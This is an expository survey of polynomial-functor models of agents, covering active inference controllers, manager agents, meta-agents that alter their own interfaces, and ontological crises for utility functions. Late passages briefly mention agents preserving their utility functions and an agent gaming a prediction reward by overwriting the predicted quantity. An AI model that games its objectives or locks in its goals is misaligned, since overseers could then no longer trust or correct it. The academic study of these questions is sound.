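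A coalgebra for u ∘ u ∘ rand is a natural candidate for modeling random changes of interface. It would give each stage a polynomial and, for every output and input, a probability distribution over next stages. Maps between such trees would need a new definition, because the existing one relies on the exchange alone to determine the next tree on each side.

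## Agents with beliefs and policies on a polynomial interface

A machine on a polynomial interface has states and rules for changing them. To make it an agent, a modeller has to add an account of what it expects the world to do, a way to revise its beliefs and a way to choose actions. Toby St Clere Smithe worked towards a definition of such agents in a series of papers from 2021 to 2024. His interfaces are single polynomials rather than trees, so they allow mode-dependence but not replacement.

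### Time steps of any length

The machines in the earlier sections mostly move one step at a time, but animals and heated rooms change continuously. Smithe therefore lets time be any set of durations that contains zero and allows addition, such as whole numbers of steps or lengths of time in hours.

A closed system then has one function for each duration t, which takes the current state to the state after t. A duration of zero must change nothing, and evolving for t and then for s must give the same result as evolving for t + s. For example, a room at 20 degrees might cool toward outdoor air that stays at 10, with the temperature difference halving every hour. The room reaches 15 degrees after one hour and 12.5 after two. A room that starts at 15 also reaches 12.5 after one hour, so evolving for one hour twice gives the same result as evolving for two hours.

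An open system can't meet these conditions by itself, because its next state depends on unspecified inputs. In *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces*, Smithe (2021) closes the system with a section σ of p, which chooses one direction σ(i) at each position i and amounts to a map from p to y. If the system receives σ(i) whenever it shows i, it runs by itself. Smithe requires an open system to meet the two conditions under every section. The interface y has only one section, so open systems on y are closed systems.

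One of Smithe's examples is a hedgehog that protects its belly by rolling into a ball. Suppose an unrolled hedgehog can feel a touch on its spines, a touch on its belly or nothing, while a rolled one can feel only a touch on its spines or nothing. Its interface is y³ + y², which has 3 × 2 = 6 sections. The hedgehog rolls up or stays rolled when it feels a touch, and unrolls or stays unrolled when it feels nothing. If a dog nudges its belly when it is unrolled and leaves it alone when it is rolled, the hedgehog alternates between the two shapes at each step.

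Taken literally, however, the definition excludes this hedgehog, because it allows only one input for each duration, however long. If the dog touches the unrolled hedgehog, the hedgehog's shape after two steps depends on whether the dog touches it again after it rolls up, and a single input can't specify both. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (Smithe, 2022) treats a one-step rule as a complete description when time comes in whole steps, so Smithe evidently means to include such systems. A modeller can define the single step and repeat it to get longer runs. Smithe's definition of an agent needs only the case where time comes in whole steps.

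### Adding chance

Let 𝒟S be the set of probability distributions over S. A stochastic machine on p assigns each state a position, as before, but assigns each direction at that position a distribution over next states instead of a single next state. It is therefore a function from S to p(𝒟S). For example, if a touch makes the unrolled hedgehog roll up nine times in ten, then in the unrolled state the machine assigns each kind of touch a distribution with probability 0.9 on "rolled" and 0.1 on "unrolled".

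Smithe also describes chance using a deterministic system that receives noise from a separate source. Splitting harsh light into a harmless and a damaging input, as in the previous section, is a small example of this.

The wiring can also be probabilistic. Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference II*, argues that even in a deterministic universe, systems perceive only part of their environment, so it is convenient to treat their interactions as uncertain. In this version, a map of polynomials has an ordinary forward function, but its backward functions return probability distributions, so it can model a cable that garbles one signal in a hundred.

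When the wiring is random, maps r ⊗ p → q correspond to maps from r to the internal hom [p, q] only if the random inputs that reach r and p are uncorrelated. They are correlated, for example, when a coin toss decides which of two receivers gets a parcel.

### Random positions

In all these stochastic machines, the output remains a fixed function of the state, because the accepted inputs depend on the output. The update rule for a state needs an entry for each accepted input. If the robot with interface y⁴ + y had a state "drowsy" in which its eyes were open with probability 0.4 and shut with probability 0.6, that state would not determine which entries the rule needs, since the robot accepts four images when its eyes are open and only a tick when they are shut.

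This problem doesn't arise on a fixed interface, where every output accepts the same inputs. A POMDP can therefore sample its observation from a distribution that depends on the hidden state.

In the 2024 paper, Smithe solves the problem for other polynomials by moving the randomness into the state. Each new state is a pair (s, i), where s is the system's hidden condition and i is the position it shows. The output map returns i, and the update draws a new pair at random. This draw determines which inputs the system accepts before the next input arrives.

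The formula for this update has an odd feature, which is that it draws the next position from the old condition. For example, suppose an alert robot has its eyes open with probability 0.9, a drowsy one with probability 0.4, and a dim image makes an alert robot drowsy half the time. If the robot is alert with open eyes and sees a dim image, the next state has these probabilities:

| Next condition and position | Position drawn from old condition | Position drawn from new condition |
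|---|---|---|
| alert, open | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| alert, shut | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| drowsy, open | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| drowsy, shut | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Smithe's formula gives the middle column, where the eyes respond to drowsiness one step late. The usual timing in a POMDP gives the right-hand column. Both combine a random update with a deterministic output, so a modeller can use either.

### Active inference

Smithe's agents come from active inference. Such an agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how observations arise and how its actions affect them. The generative process is whatever produces the observations and receives the actions, and it may differ from the model. The agent uses its observations to infer the hidden state of the world, then uses the model to predict what each action would lead to. The modeller normally specifies a prior probability distribution over goal states or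 observations instead of a reward, as *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) explains. The agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which is low when an action is likely to bring about the preferred observations and to reduce the agent's uncertainty.

Researchers call the boundary between such an agent and its environment a Markov blanket. Smithe considers this notion informal and much disputed, and proposes polynomials as a precise replacement.

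### A generative model and its controller

In the 2024 paper, Smithe defines an agent with interface p and state set S as a pair of systems:

- a generative model, which is a stochastic machine on p with states S;
- a controller, which is a Moore machine on [p, y] with states 𝒟S.

The controller's state is the agent's current belief, a probability distribution over the states of the model. The controller's output map is the agent's policy, and its update map performs inference.

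The controller has the interface [p, y] so that it can supply the model with an input at every step. The agent needs these inputs to run its model forward and predict the results of its actions. The evaluation map [p, y] ⊗ p → y joins the controller to the model, forming a closed system that the agent can run without outside signals.

**Smithe's definition reverses the roles of positions and directions.** In earlier sections, a robot's positions were its outputs and its directions were the signals it received. Here, the system with interface p is the agent's model of the world. Its positions are the observations the world can produce, and its directions are the actions the agent can take after each observation.

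In the fixed case, there is a set O of observations and a set A of actions, so p = Oy^A. A map from Oy^A to y chooses an action for every observation, so these maps form the set A^O of functions from O to A. Each map has one direction for every observation, so

[Oy^A, y] = A^O y^O.

A controller with states T therefore has an output map T → A^O and an update map T × O → T. The output map amounts to a function T × O → A. If T is 𝒟S, the controller has two functions:

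- policy: 𝒟S × O → A, which takes a belief and an observation to an action;
- inference: 𝒟S × O → 𝒟S, which takes a belief and an observation to a new belief.

These are the components of an ordinary active inference agent. The controller differs slightly from the machine on Ay^O that an earlier section used for the agent in a POMDP. That machine outputs an action before it receives the current observation, so it responds one step late, like the thermostat. Smithe's controller outputs a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, so the action can depend on the current one.

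The definition also works when the actions depend on the observation. Consider a person who might ride a bicycle, with the interface

{no bicycle}y^{walk} + {bicycle nearby}y^{walk, mount} + {riding}y^{pedal, steer, dismount},

or y + y² + y³ for short. A rule chooses one action for each observation, so there are 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 rules, and the controller's interface is 6y³. A fixed interface with the same three observations and all five actions would give the controller 5³ = 125 rules, including many that have the person steer without a bicycle.

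Suppose the person is riding and believes with probability 0.8 that the tyres are sound. Sound tyres always let the ride continue, while a leaking tyre ends it half the time and leaves the person standing next to the bicycle. If the person pedals, the predicted probabilities are 0.8 for riding on sound tyres, 0.1 for riding on a leaking tyre and 0.1 for standing next to a bicycle with a leak. If the next observation is "riding", the probability that the tyres are sound rises to 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. If it is "bicycle nearby", the person becomes certain of a leak. The next rule can therefore assign "pedal" to the first observation and "walk" to the second.

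Smithe's definition specifies only the inputs and outputs of the policy and inference functions. It doesn't require inference to follow Bayes' rule or the policy to minimise expected free energy, and it doesn't include the agent's preferences. A controller that never changes its belief therefore satisfies the definition, just as a market that never changes its weights qualifies as a dynamic operad.

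Smithe's *Compositional Active Inference II* supplies part of what is missing by defining an "approximate inference doctrine", a way to turn statistical models into dynamical systems that perform inference. Connecting two models corresponds to connecting their systems. One doctrine covers models built from Gaussian distributions, and another also learns the models' parameters. A modeller could use these systems for inference but would still have to specify how the agent chooses actions.

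### Typed policies

In standard active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions, and every sequence is valid because every action is always available. On a polynomial interface, a sequence is valid only if each action is available when the agent comes to take it. Smithe calls these policies typed, by analogy with programming languages that reject a program that passes text to a function that takes only numbers.

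To simplify the bicycle example, suppose the bicycle is always nearby and each action has only one possible result. On foot, the person can walk or mount. While riding, they can pedal, steer or dismount. These five actions form 125 sequences of three, but only 13 are valid for someone who starts on foot. For example, "mount, pedal, dismount" is valid, but "pedal, mount, walk" is invalid because a person on foot cannot pedal.

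Plans are harder to check when the results of actions are uncertain. The person might fail to mount, and "pedal" is available at the next step only if they succeed. The polynomial gives the actions available for each observation but not which observation comes next, so a program can't approve "mount, pedal" in advance. It would have to check a plan that gives an action for each possible observation, such as "pedal" after a successful mount and "try again" after a failed one.

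Smithe gets a stronger result when the polynomial comes from a category, with the objects as positions and the arrows that leave each object as its directions. Every arrow ends at a definite object, so a program can check whether a sequence of arrows is valid without predicting anything. A valid sequence also composes into a single arrow. For example, "mount, pedal, dismount" is one arrow that starts and ends at "on foot".

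Smithe regards typed policies as a step towards safer artificial agents, because software could check a policy before the agent acts on it. But a type check establishes only that each action is available, and an available action can still be harmful, such as steering a bicycle into a wall. Excluding harmful policies requires further conditions. Smithe proposes to state goals and constraints in a logic of systems, where the same condition may hold when an agent interacts with one system and fail when it interacts with another. The paper only briefly sketches this logic and doesn't apply it to an example.

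### Fixed observations

The controller's interface also limits which changes an agent can undergo. As we saw earlier, [p, y] is always a monomial. Since y has only one direction, every map from p to y has exactly one direction for each position of p, so

[p, y] = (∏ p[i]) y^{p(1)},

where the product runs over all positions i of p. The number of rules depends on which actions are available after each observation, but the controller must always accept every observation in p(1).

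Smithe's definition therefore covers changing actions better than changing sensors. It handles the cyclist well but not the person with shut eyes, even though shut eyes are Smithe's own example of mode-dependence. In the definition of an agent, sense-data are positions of p, so a robot that can see four images needs four positions for them and a fifth for "nothing". Its controller accepts all five whether its eyes are open or shut. The fifth position is the "blank" observation that modellers add to POMDPs.

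The sensor that falls from 100 readings to ten has the same problem, since the controller must still accept the lost readings. But accepting them helps an agent that wrongly believes its sensor is damaged. If its model gives the lost readings a small positive probability, the agent can correct its belief when it receives one, which it couldn't do if its interface excluded them.

The interface excludes unavailable actions based only on the current observation. If a locked door looks the same as an unlocked one, "open the door" must be available in both cases, with an update that leaves the locked door shut.

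The modeller also has to give every observation at least one action, even if it is only "wait". If p[i] is empty for any i, the product formula gives [p, y] = 0, so no controller can exist. For example, the interface y⁴ + 1 has no controller, although a machine can have this interface and halt.

### A richer outer interface

The observations are fixed because y has only one direction. Smithe also allows a polynomial q in place of y to represent the boundary with a wider context. The model's interface is then [q, p] and the controller's is [p, q]. At a map φ, the controller receives an observation i together with a direction of q at φ(i), so the inputs it accepts can depend on φ.

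This gives a possible way to model a shut eye. Suppose p = 2y², with two observations of the robot's posture, "standing" and "lying", and two actions after each. Let q = y⁴ + y be the robot's eyes, with four images when they are open and a tick when they are shut. For each posture, a map from p to q either opens the eyes and assigns an action to each image, in 2⁴ = 16 ways, or shuts them and assigns an action to the tick, in 2 ways. The controller's interface is therefore

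[p, q] = 256y⁸ + 64y⁵ + 4y².

If the map opens the eyes in both postures, the controller accepts eight combinations of a posture and an image. If it shuts them in both, the controller accepts only two inputs, each a posture with a tick, so the interface no longer needs a "blank" image.

The natural candidate to supply the images is the robot's environment, which has the interface [q, y] = 4y², as before. A map [p, q] ⊗ [q, y] → [p, y] connects the environment to the controller. Together they have the interface [p, y] = 4y², which always accepts the same two postures. The accepted inputs can therefore change at a boundary inside the whole system while the observations in p stay fixed.

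### Manager agents

Smithe mainly uses the outer interface for agents that manage other agents. A manager's outer interface q is the parallel product of the interfaces of the agents below it. If the agents below have interfaces By^C and Dy^E, and the group as a whole has interface Oy^A, the manager consists of these parts:

| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Model: prediction | state, lower agents' observations | group's observation |
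| Model: lower actions | state, lower agents' observations, group's action | an action for each lower agent |
| Model: transition | state, lower agents' observations, group's action | probabilities of the next state |
| Controller: messages | belief, group's observation | an observation for each lower agent |
| Controller: policy | belief, group's observation, lower agents' actions | group's action |
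| Controller: inference | belief, group's observation, lower agents' actions | new belief |

For example, we could divide the cyclist into a manager and two lower agents, one for the legs and one for the arms. When the manager observes that the bicycle is drifting left, its controller might send "pulled left" to the arms as their observation. The arms' policy then chooses "turn right". The manager receives this action and the legs' action, and selects "correct course" as the action of the whole cyclist.

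The manager's controller influences the lower agents through what they observe rather than by sending orders, and they choose their own actions. The manager's model assigns an action to each lower agent as part of predicting what the group will do. The definition doesn't require these predicted actions to match the ones the agents choose, so the model may predict that the arms turn right while the arms' policy keeps them still. A modeller who wants the manager to understand its subordinates has to require that they match.

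Once the lower agents are connected, the group has interface Oy^A, and an outsider can't see how the manager organised it. The group can then be a lower agent for another manager. Smithe derives deep active inference as a special case, in which a hierarchy of models forms a chain and each level's predictions are the actions of the level below.

However, a group built this way doesn't quite meet Smithe's definition of an agent, which requires the controller's states to be the distributions over the model's states. If a manager has model states S and a lower agent has model states T, the model of the group has states S × T, so its controller should hold beliefs in 𝒟(S × T). But connecting the two controllers gives a pair of separate beliefs, one in 𝒟S and one in 𝒟T. Suppose the manager's state records whether the front tyre leaks, the lower agent's state records whether the rear tyre leaks,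 and a nail has punctured either both tyres or neither, with equal probability. The separate beliefs give each tyre a 0.5 probability of leaking. Treated as independent, they imply a probability of 0.25 that only the front tyre leaks, when the true probability is zero. To meet the definition, the modeller must give the group a new controller with joint beliefs.

The manager also has a fixed list of subordinates, each with a fixed polynomial. Only the "meta-agents" that Smithe sketches in the same paper could change that list.

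### The promised full paper

In the 2024 paper, Smithe promised a full version soon. Its appendices define agents and managers, but leave several details to the reader and report no experiments. Neither the full paper nor an implementation seems to have appeared since. The csauthors.net page *Toby St Clere Smithe* lists at least 15 papers from 2018 to 2025, but no full version of this one.

*AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025), also on that list, deals with the related problem of building inference for a complicated model from inference for its parts. It uses a chain rule for Bayes' rule, similar to the chain rule that lets backpropagation work one layer at a time. To infer a cause from a distant effect, one first infers the link between them, using the probabilities that the cause predicts for that link, and then infers the cause from the link.

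Suppose a tyre leaks with probability 0.2. It feels soft with probability 0.9 if it leaks and 0.1 if it doesn't. A ride is slow with probability 0.8 on a soft tyre and 0.3 on a firm one. After a slow ride, the calculation has three steps:

1. Before the ride, the probability of a soft tyre is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.
2. After the slow ride, it rises to 0.26 × 0.8 / (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.3) ≈ 0.484.
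3. The probability of a leak is about 0.692 for a soft tyre and 0.027 for a firm one, so overall it is 0.484 × 0.692 + 0.516 × 0.027 ≈ 0.349.

Applying Bayes' rule directly to leaks and slow rides gives the same answer. Smithe and Perin's version also keeps the link in the combined model, so the result includes joint beliefs about the leak and the softness. The connected controllers of a manager and its subordinates lack joint beliefs, and this method might help to supply them. But the framework is for fitting probabilistic models rather than choosing actions, and Smithe and Perin leave its implementation to future work.

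## Agents whose actions change their own interface

The cyclist in the previous section can choose to mount the bicycle only because the modeller has already included pedalling and steering in the interface. To choose a new interface, an agent needs actions that can change the one it has. Smithe proposed such agents in 2024, after an earlier theory in which an agent acts by changing its shape.

### Acting by changing shape

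*Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2022) treats every action as a change in the shape of a system's boundary. A hedgehog changes shape by rolling up, a person who picks up chalk changes the combined shape of hand and chalk, and even entering a video call counts as a change of shape. The paper calls a system's polynomial p its "phenotype" and the set p(1) of positions its "morphology". Each position is a configuration of the system, and its directions are the signals the system can receive in that configuration.

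The system contains a statistical model that predicts its position and its signals. The system acts by drawing a position from these predictions. It then observes its actual position and signals, and revises its beliefs. It can reduce a mismatch between prediction and observation either by changing its beliefs or by moving. Smithe gives it a prior with high precision (small variance) so that it tends to move instead of changing its beliefs.

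For example, suppose an animal's prior for its temperature centres on 37 degrees, and its sensor reads 39. If the prior is nine times as precise as the sensor, Bayes' rule for normal distributions raises the animal's estimate only to 37.2, and most of the mismatch remains until the animal moves into the shade. If the sensor is nine times as precise as the prior, the estimate rises to 38.8 and the animal has little reason to move. Smithe models homeostasis this way, as a system keeping a quantity such as temperature or blood pH within an acceptable range. The prior must have some variance, or the animal would never update its beliefs and its actions would no longer depend on its real temperature.

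Morphogenesis, the process by which cells arrange themselves into a body, combines several systems of this kind. Each cell senses the local concentration of a signalling molecule, and its prior specifies the concentration at its proper place. A map of polynomials takes the positions of all the cells and determines what each one senses. Suppose three cells sit on a line of squares, and each raises the concentration by 1 in every square next to it. The priors specify a concentration of 1 for two of the cells and 2 for the third. All three cells sense the concentrations their priors specify only if they occupy consecutive squares with the third cell in the middle.

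Smithe only points towards a theory of autopoiesis, in which a system produces and maintains itself. The system's target would be something like "maintain my morphology", which Smithe notes "appears self-referential". One suggestion is a prior that avoids a configuration representing dissolution.

In all three cases, the polynomial stays the same and only the position changes. Smithe's cells move, but they don't grow receptors or divide, and they don't change their interface by dying, as Spivak's stem cells can. If "morphology" means p(1), a system always maintains it, because even a dissolved system is at a position in p(1), and avoiding that position is homeostasis with a different target.

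A living cell builds its own membrane, whereas in a polynomial model the modeller supplies the boundary. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes processes such as autopoiesis, which generate an organism's boundary, from the Markov blanket, which describes it statistically. A polynomial also only describes the boundary. In the conference draft, *Polynomial Life* (2021), Smithe expected polynomials to formalise Markov blankets and clear up much of the confusion about them. The published version says only that they will help. Smithe's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023), lists active inference and "the mathematics of life" among its future directions.

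### The meta-agent

In the 2024 paper, Smithe goes further and gathers interfaces and models into a category on which an agent can act. Its objects are triples (p, S, ϑ), where p is an interface and ϑ is a generative model on p with states S. An arrow from (p, S, ϑ) to (p′, S′, ϑ′) has two parts:

- a map of polynomials φ: p → p′, which translates the interface;
- a translation f from S to S′, which may be random, in which case it sends each old state to a distribution over new states.

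The translation must preserve the dynamics. If a state is first translated and then updated in the new model, the result must be the same as if it is first updated in the old model and then translated. When f is an ordinary function, this means that

ϑ′(f(s), d) = f(ϑ(s, back(d))),

for every old state s and every new direction d, where back is the backward function of φ at the position that s shows. Smithe states this condition for updates only. The examples below assume that the new state also shows the translated position of the old one, in line with the definition of a morphism of coalgebras.

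The standard name for this way of combining models on different interfaces is the Grothendieck construction, and Smithe calls the resulting category ∫Gen. The meta-agent's interface is then

Σ p(1) y^{arrows out of (p, S, ϑ)}, with one term for each triple (p, S, ϑ).

In Smithe's definition of an agent, positions are observations and directions are actions. The sum means that the meta-agent observes which interface and model it currently has. The factor p(1) adds an observation made through that interface. The exponent contains every arrow out of the current triple, so an action is a change of structure, or no change if the arrow is the identity.

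Suppose a modeller keeps only two triples: "sighted", with two possible observations, and "blind", with one. The only arrow apart from the two identities goes from "sighted" to "blind". The meta-agent's interface is then 2y² + y, since it has two actions while sighted (staying sighted or going blind) and one while blind (staying blind).

A policy is a sequence of arrows, each starting where the last one ended. A policy could expand a model, reduce it, and then replace its interface. Smithe interprets the structures as possible explanations of the observed data, so planning means exploring different explanations.

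The polynomial leaves several parts of such an agent unspecified. It doesn't include ordinary actions, because the directions of p don't appear in it, so some other controller must do the walking and pedalling. The triples contain models but no controllers. An arrow can translate a belief, since f turns a distribution over S into one over S′, but it doesn't translate a policy. Smithe suggests extending the construction to whole agents in future work. The polynomial also doesn't determine the result of an action. The modeller must add the rule that the meta-agent arrives at the triple where its chosen arrow ends, and the next observation must come from the world.

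### Gaining and losing a sensor

The paper opens with the question of how to model someone getting on a bicycle, and Smithe's answer is to use agents that can manipulate their own structure. We can test this claim on a very small machine, first interpreting directions as sensor signals.

Suppose a machine has a light sensor that reads "dark" or "bright", so its interface is y². It has two states, and moves to "day" when the reading is "bright" and to "night" when it is "dark". If it loses the sensor, its interface becomes y, which accepts only a tick. A map from y² to y assigns one of the two readings to that tick, so there are two such maps. If the map selects "dark", the machine goes to "night" and stays there. The map therefore fixes the missing input at a default value, which is a reasonable model of a sensor stuck at zero. To represent an unknown reading, the modeller could use one of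 the random maps from the previous section, which might return "dark" 70% of the time.

Now suppose a machine without a sensor switches between "day" and "night" at every tick, and gains one. There is only one map from y to y², and it sends both readings back to the tick. For any old state s, the condition on arrows then gives

ϑ′(f(s), dark) = f(ϑ(s, tick)) = ϑ′(f(s), bright).

From any state carried over from the old model, the next state is also carried over and doesn't depend on the new sensor. The new model may have other states in which light affects what happens next, but the machine can't reach them from the carried-over states. An arrow that keeps "day" and "night" apart can lead to only one of the 16 deterministic two-state machines on y², the one that switches state whatever the light.

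A longer policy doesn't help, because any sequence of arrows from the old machine to a machine on y² composes into a single arrow, which must satisfy the same condition.

*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of translation for fixed interfaces. The translation may merge several new actions into one old action or leave an old action unused, but the system's states stay the same. It merges a new sensor's readings and leaves a reading unused when a sensor is lost.

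The result also applies to actuators. If directions are actions, y → y² describes an agent that goes from one action to two. For example, a person whose only action is "walk" might get on a bicycle and have "pedal" and "steer" instead. Both new actions map back to "walk", so in the person's new model, pedalling and steering have exactly the same effect as walking did.

New positions have the same problem. A map from y to 2y sends the old position to one of the two new ones, so every state carried over has that position. If positions are outputs, the machine never produces its new output, and if they are observations, the model predicts that the new observation will never occur. An arrow can therefore put the person on the bicycle, but it can't update their behavior or predictions to reflect what they can now do.

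### Possible repairs

A modeller could use random translations, which need to preserve the dynamics only on average. Suppose a robot's model has one state, and the robot gains a button that it can press or leave alone. The new model has two states, in which a hidden lamp is on or off, and pressing the button switches between them. The translation sends the old state to each new state with probability 1/2. Pressing the button swaps the two states, which leaves this distribution unchanged, so the translation is valid even though the button has an effect in each state.

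But this doesn't help when the model should store a light sensor's last reading. The model would have to be in the state "last reading bright" with certainty after a bright reading and in "last reading dark" with certainty after a dark one, whereas the condition requires the same distribution in both cases.

Even the lamp's button can't affect what the robot expects to observe. After any sequence of inputs, the distribution over new states is a translation of the distribution over old states, which did not depend on the button. Translations preserve positions, so every prediction about future observations is also unchanged.

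The agent could also restart in a new state. The new model could include the old "day" and "night" along with states that respond to light, and the agent could start in one of the states that respond to light. However, the arrow doesn't determine which one, or how to keep what the agent already knew. Smithe also defines models with a starting distribution, where every arrow must carry the old distribution to the new one, which rules out such a restart.

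The most promising repair is to reverse the arrows so they run from the new model to the old. For the machine that gains a sensor, the arrow uses a map from y² to y, which picks a default reading, such as "dark". The new machine must behave like the old one in the dark but can do anything in bright light. Four of the 16 machines meet this condition, including one that returns to "day" whenever the light is bright. If either reading may be the default, seven machines qualify.

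Reversed arrows fit the idea that a new model should agree with the old one in the situations the old one covered. But the agent then has to transfer its beliefs in the opposite direction to the arrow. If the new model divides "day" into "sunny" and "cloudy", the arrow sends both to "day", and the agent must decide how to split its belief in "day" between them. Replacing one sensor with another would need two arrows, one from the old model and one from the new, meeting at a model with neither sensor. Smithe's polynomial includes only arrows out of the current triple, so a meta-agent that worked this way would need a different interface.

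A modeller could also drop the condition on dynamics. *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026) defines a category of bodies, where each object is a pair of a sensory space and a space of motor commands. Some arrows replace the body's sensors or effectors with different ones. The objects contain no model of the world, so an arrow has no dynamics to preserve, but it also can't determine what the agent should expect from its new body.

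### The meta-agent's place on its own list

For a meta-agent literally to change its own structure, it would have to be one of the triples in its own interface.

The sum over all triples is too large to be a polynomial if S can be any set. The modeller must restrict the sets allowed, as Spivak does with the universe U for polynomial trees. A similar restriction would make Smithe's sum a polynomial, but it would also exclude the meta-agent.

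For example, there are infinitely many models with finite sets, and the meta-agent needs at least one position for each, so its own interface is infinite.

Raising the limit doesn't help, because the meta-agent is always too large for its own list. Suppose the list contains every model up to some size, and let P be the meta-agent's set of positions. If P were within the limit, the list would include models with P as their set of states. Consider only those that never change state and show either 0 or 1 in each state. There is one such model for every function from P to {0, 1}, and by Cantor's theorem there are more of these functions than elements of P. But P has at least one element for every model on the list, so P can't be within the limit.

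A larger meta-agent could have the first one on its list, and a still larger one could have the second on its list. Each can change the agents below it but not itself. If a modeller treats the whole arrangement as one agent, that agent changes part of its own structure, but the part that chooses the changes stays fixed.

An agent that works with programs instead of sets can avoid this limit. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes programs that read and rewrite other programs. Such a program can even obtain and use its own text, by Kleene's recursion theorem. Cantor's argument no longer applies, because most of the functions counted in it have no program.

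The drawback is that the agent can't always check what it is choosing. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish, so none can always determine whether a text on the list is a working model or whether a proposed translation preserves the dynamics. Smithe valued policies made of arrows partly because software could check them in advance. To keep that advantage, the modeller would have to restrict the agent to programs that are easier to check, which might exclude the agent's own program.

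*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) models an agent that can change the part of itself that chooses its changes. It defines an agent as a random process that handles both tasks from users and tasks that require it to modify itself in response to a failure. Once the agent adopts a modification, the modified agent generates the next one.

### Which changes an agent should want

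An agent needs a reason to choose one possible change over another. Smithe writes that "one might imagine" a meta-agent that minimises free energy and so seeks the structure that best explains its observations. The paper doesn't calculate the free energy of any structural change.

Simple cases suggest that this would be difficult. *Polynomial Life* defines free energy as an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model. With exact inference, the two are equal. Suppose a sensor has two equally likely readings that the agent can't predict. Its surprise is log 2, or about 0.69, at every step. A map from 2y to y merges the readings into one observation with probability 1, which reduces the surprise to zero. An agent that compared these numbers directly would merge the readings and lose the ability to tell them apart.

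The comparison is unfair because the two models predict different data. But a meta-agent needs a fair way to compare interfaces in order to choose between them. Expected free energy might favour keeping the sensor, because it also takes uncertainty into account, but Smithe doesn't extend it to changes of structure.

The opposite difficulty arises if the interface and the meaning of its observations stay the same. An arrow that preserves positions and dynamics then leads to a model with the same predictions as the original for every belief carried over. The observations are equally surprising under both models, so minimising surprise gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The agent could use such an arrow to simplify its model, but not to find a better explanation of the data.

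Other theories measure what an interface lets an agent do. Empowerment is the influence that an agent's actions can have on its future observations, and plasticity is the influence that its observations can have on its actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agents relative to one interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two elements. The definitions alone don't provide a way to compare an agent before and after its interface changes. They also exclude the blind robot, because it has only one observation.

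*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a self-described working draft, addresses the question more directly. Csaky divides an interface into settings that the agent controls, such as a camera's mode, and conditions that belong to the environment, such as whether something blocks the view. The designer specifies which facts the agent should identify. The agent's remaining uncertainty about those facts can then be measured in bits, and any new sensor that eliminates it must supply at least that many bits.

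Suppose a closed box contains one of eight equally likely codes. Reading the code would give a robot three bits of information, but the robot must open the lid before its camera can read it, and opening the lid reveals nothing about the code. Csaky proves that an agent that evaluates information gain or expected free energy only one step ahead can give such a preparatory action the same value as a useless one, so it may never open the box. Csaky's alternative, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, also rewards progress towards conditions that make an informative observation possible, which gives the robot a reason to open the lid.

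Csaky's other examples show why prediction alone is a poor goal. An agent rewarded for predicting a quantity correctly can overwrite it and then predict the value it chose. The robot could set the code to 000 without learning the original. Ungated empowerment, which rewards any kind of control, can lead an agent to focus on controlling a dial that has nothing to do with the box.

This gives an agent a reason to improve its access to the world, but only its access to facts the designer has chosen. The POMDP also fixes the possible settings, so an agent can value opening a known lid but not acquiring a sensor that the model leaves out.

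### Whether goals survive the change

An agent's goals may also change when its structure does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions, which score outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goals. But a utility function defined on the states of one model doesn't assign values to the states of a new model, so the agent must first work out what preserving it would mean.

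de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms may have the goal of keeping a room warm. If it adopts a quantum model without atoms as basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear definition.

De Blanc solves this with a random map from the states of the new model to those of the old one. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to. A computer searches for maps in both directions that preserve the effects of actions and the probabilities of observations as closely as possible.

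In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table below shows the results for the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column shows how the same map translates a different goal, standing on the third square.

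| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end doesn't change. The target of the other goal moves to the fourth square, and the agent gets partial credit for the third. Whether the agent originally wanted this depends on why it wanted to stand there, which its utility function doesn't specify.

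A meta-agent couldn't make this change, because no arrow leads from the four-square model to the five-square one. Whatever state the old model starts in, four moves left must take its translation to the left end of the new corridor, and four moves right must then take it through the other four squares. Matching all five squares takes five different states, but the old model has only four. No arrow leads the other way either, because the ends are three moves apart in the four-square model and four in the five-square one. De Blanc's maps can connect the models because they only have to preserve the dynamics approximately.

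The direction of an arrow also matters for goals. An agent can use a translation from old states to new ones to carry its beliefs forward, but to carry over a utility function it needs a translation from new states to old. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be on, and moves to a simpler model that merges "on" and "off". It can easily transfer its belief, but the merged state has no definite utility. If the arrows were reversed, the agent could transfer its goal but would need extra information to transfer its belief. An agent that changes its structure in both directions therefore needs more than Smithe's arrows to keep both its knowledge and its goals.

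De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and leaves the problem of replacing them to others. Under this assumption, designers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goals on sequences of observations, which don't change when its model does. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers usually care about the world and not about an agent's sensor readings. The approach also stops working if the agent replaces its sensors, because it may no longer be able to make the observations that define its goal.

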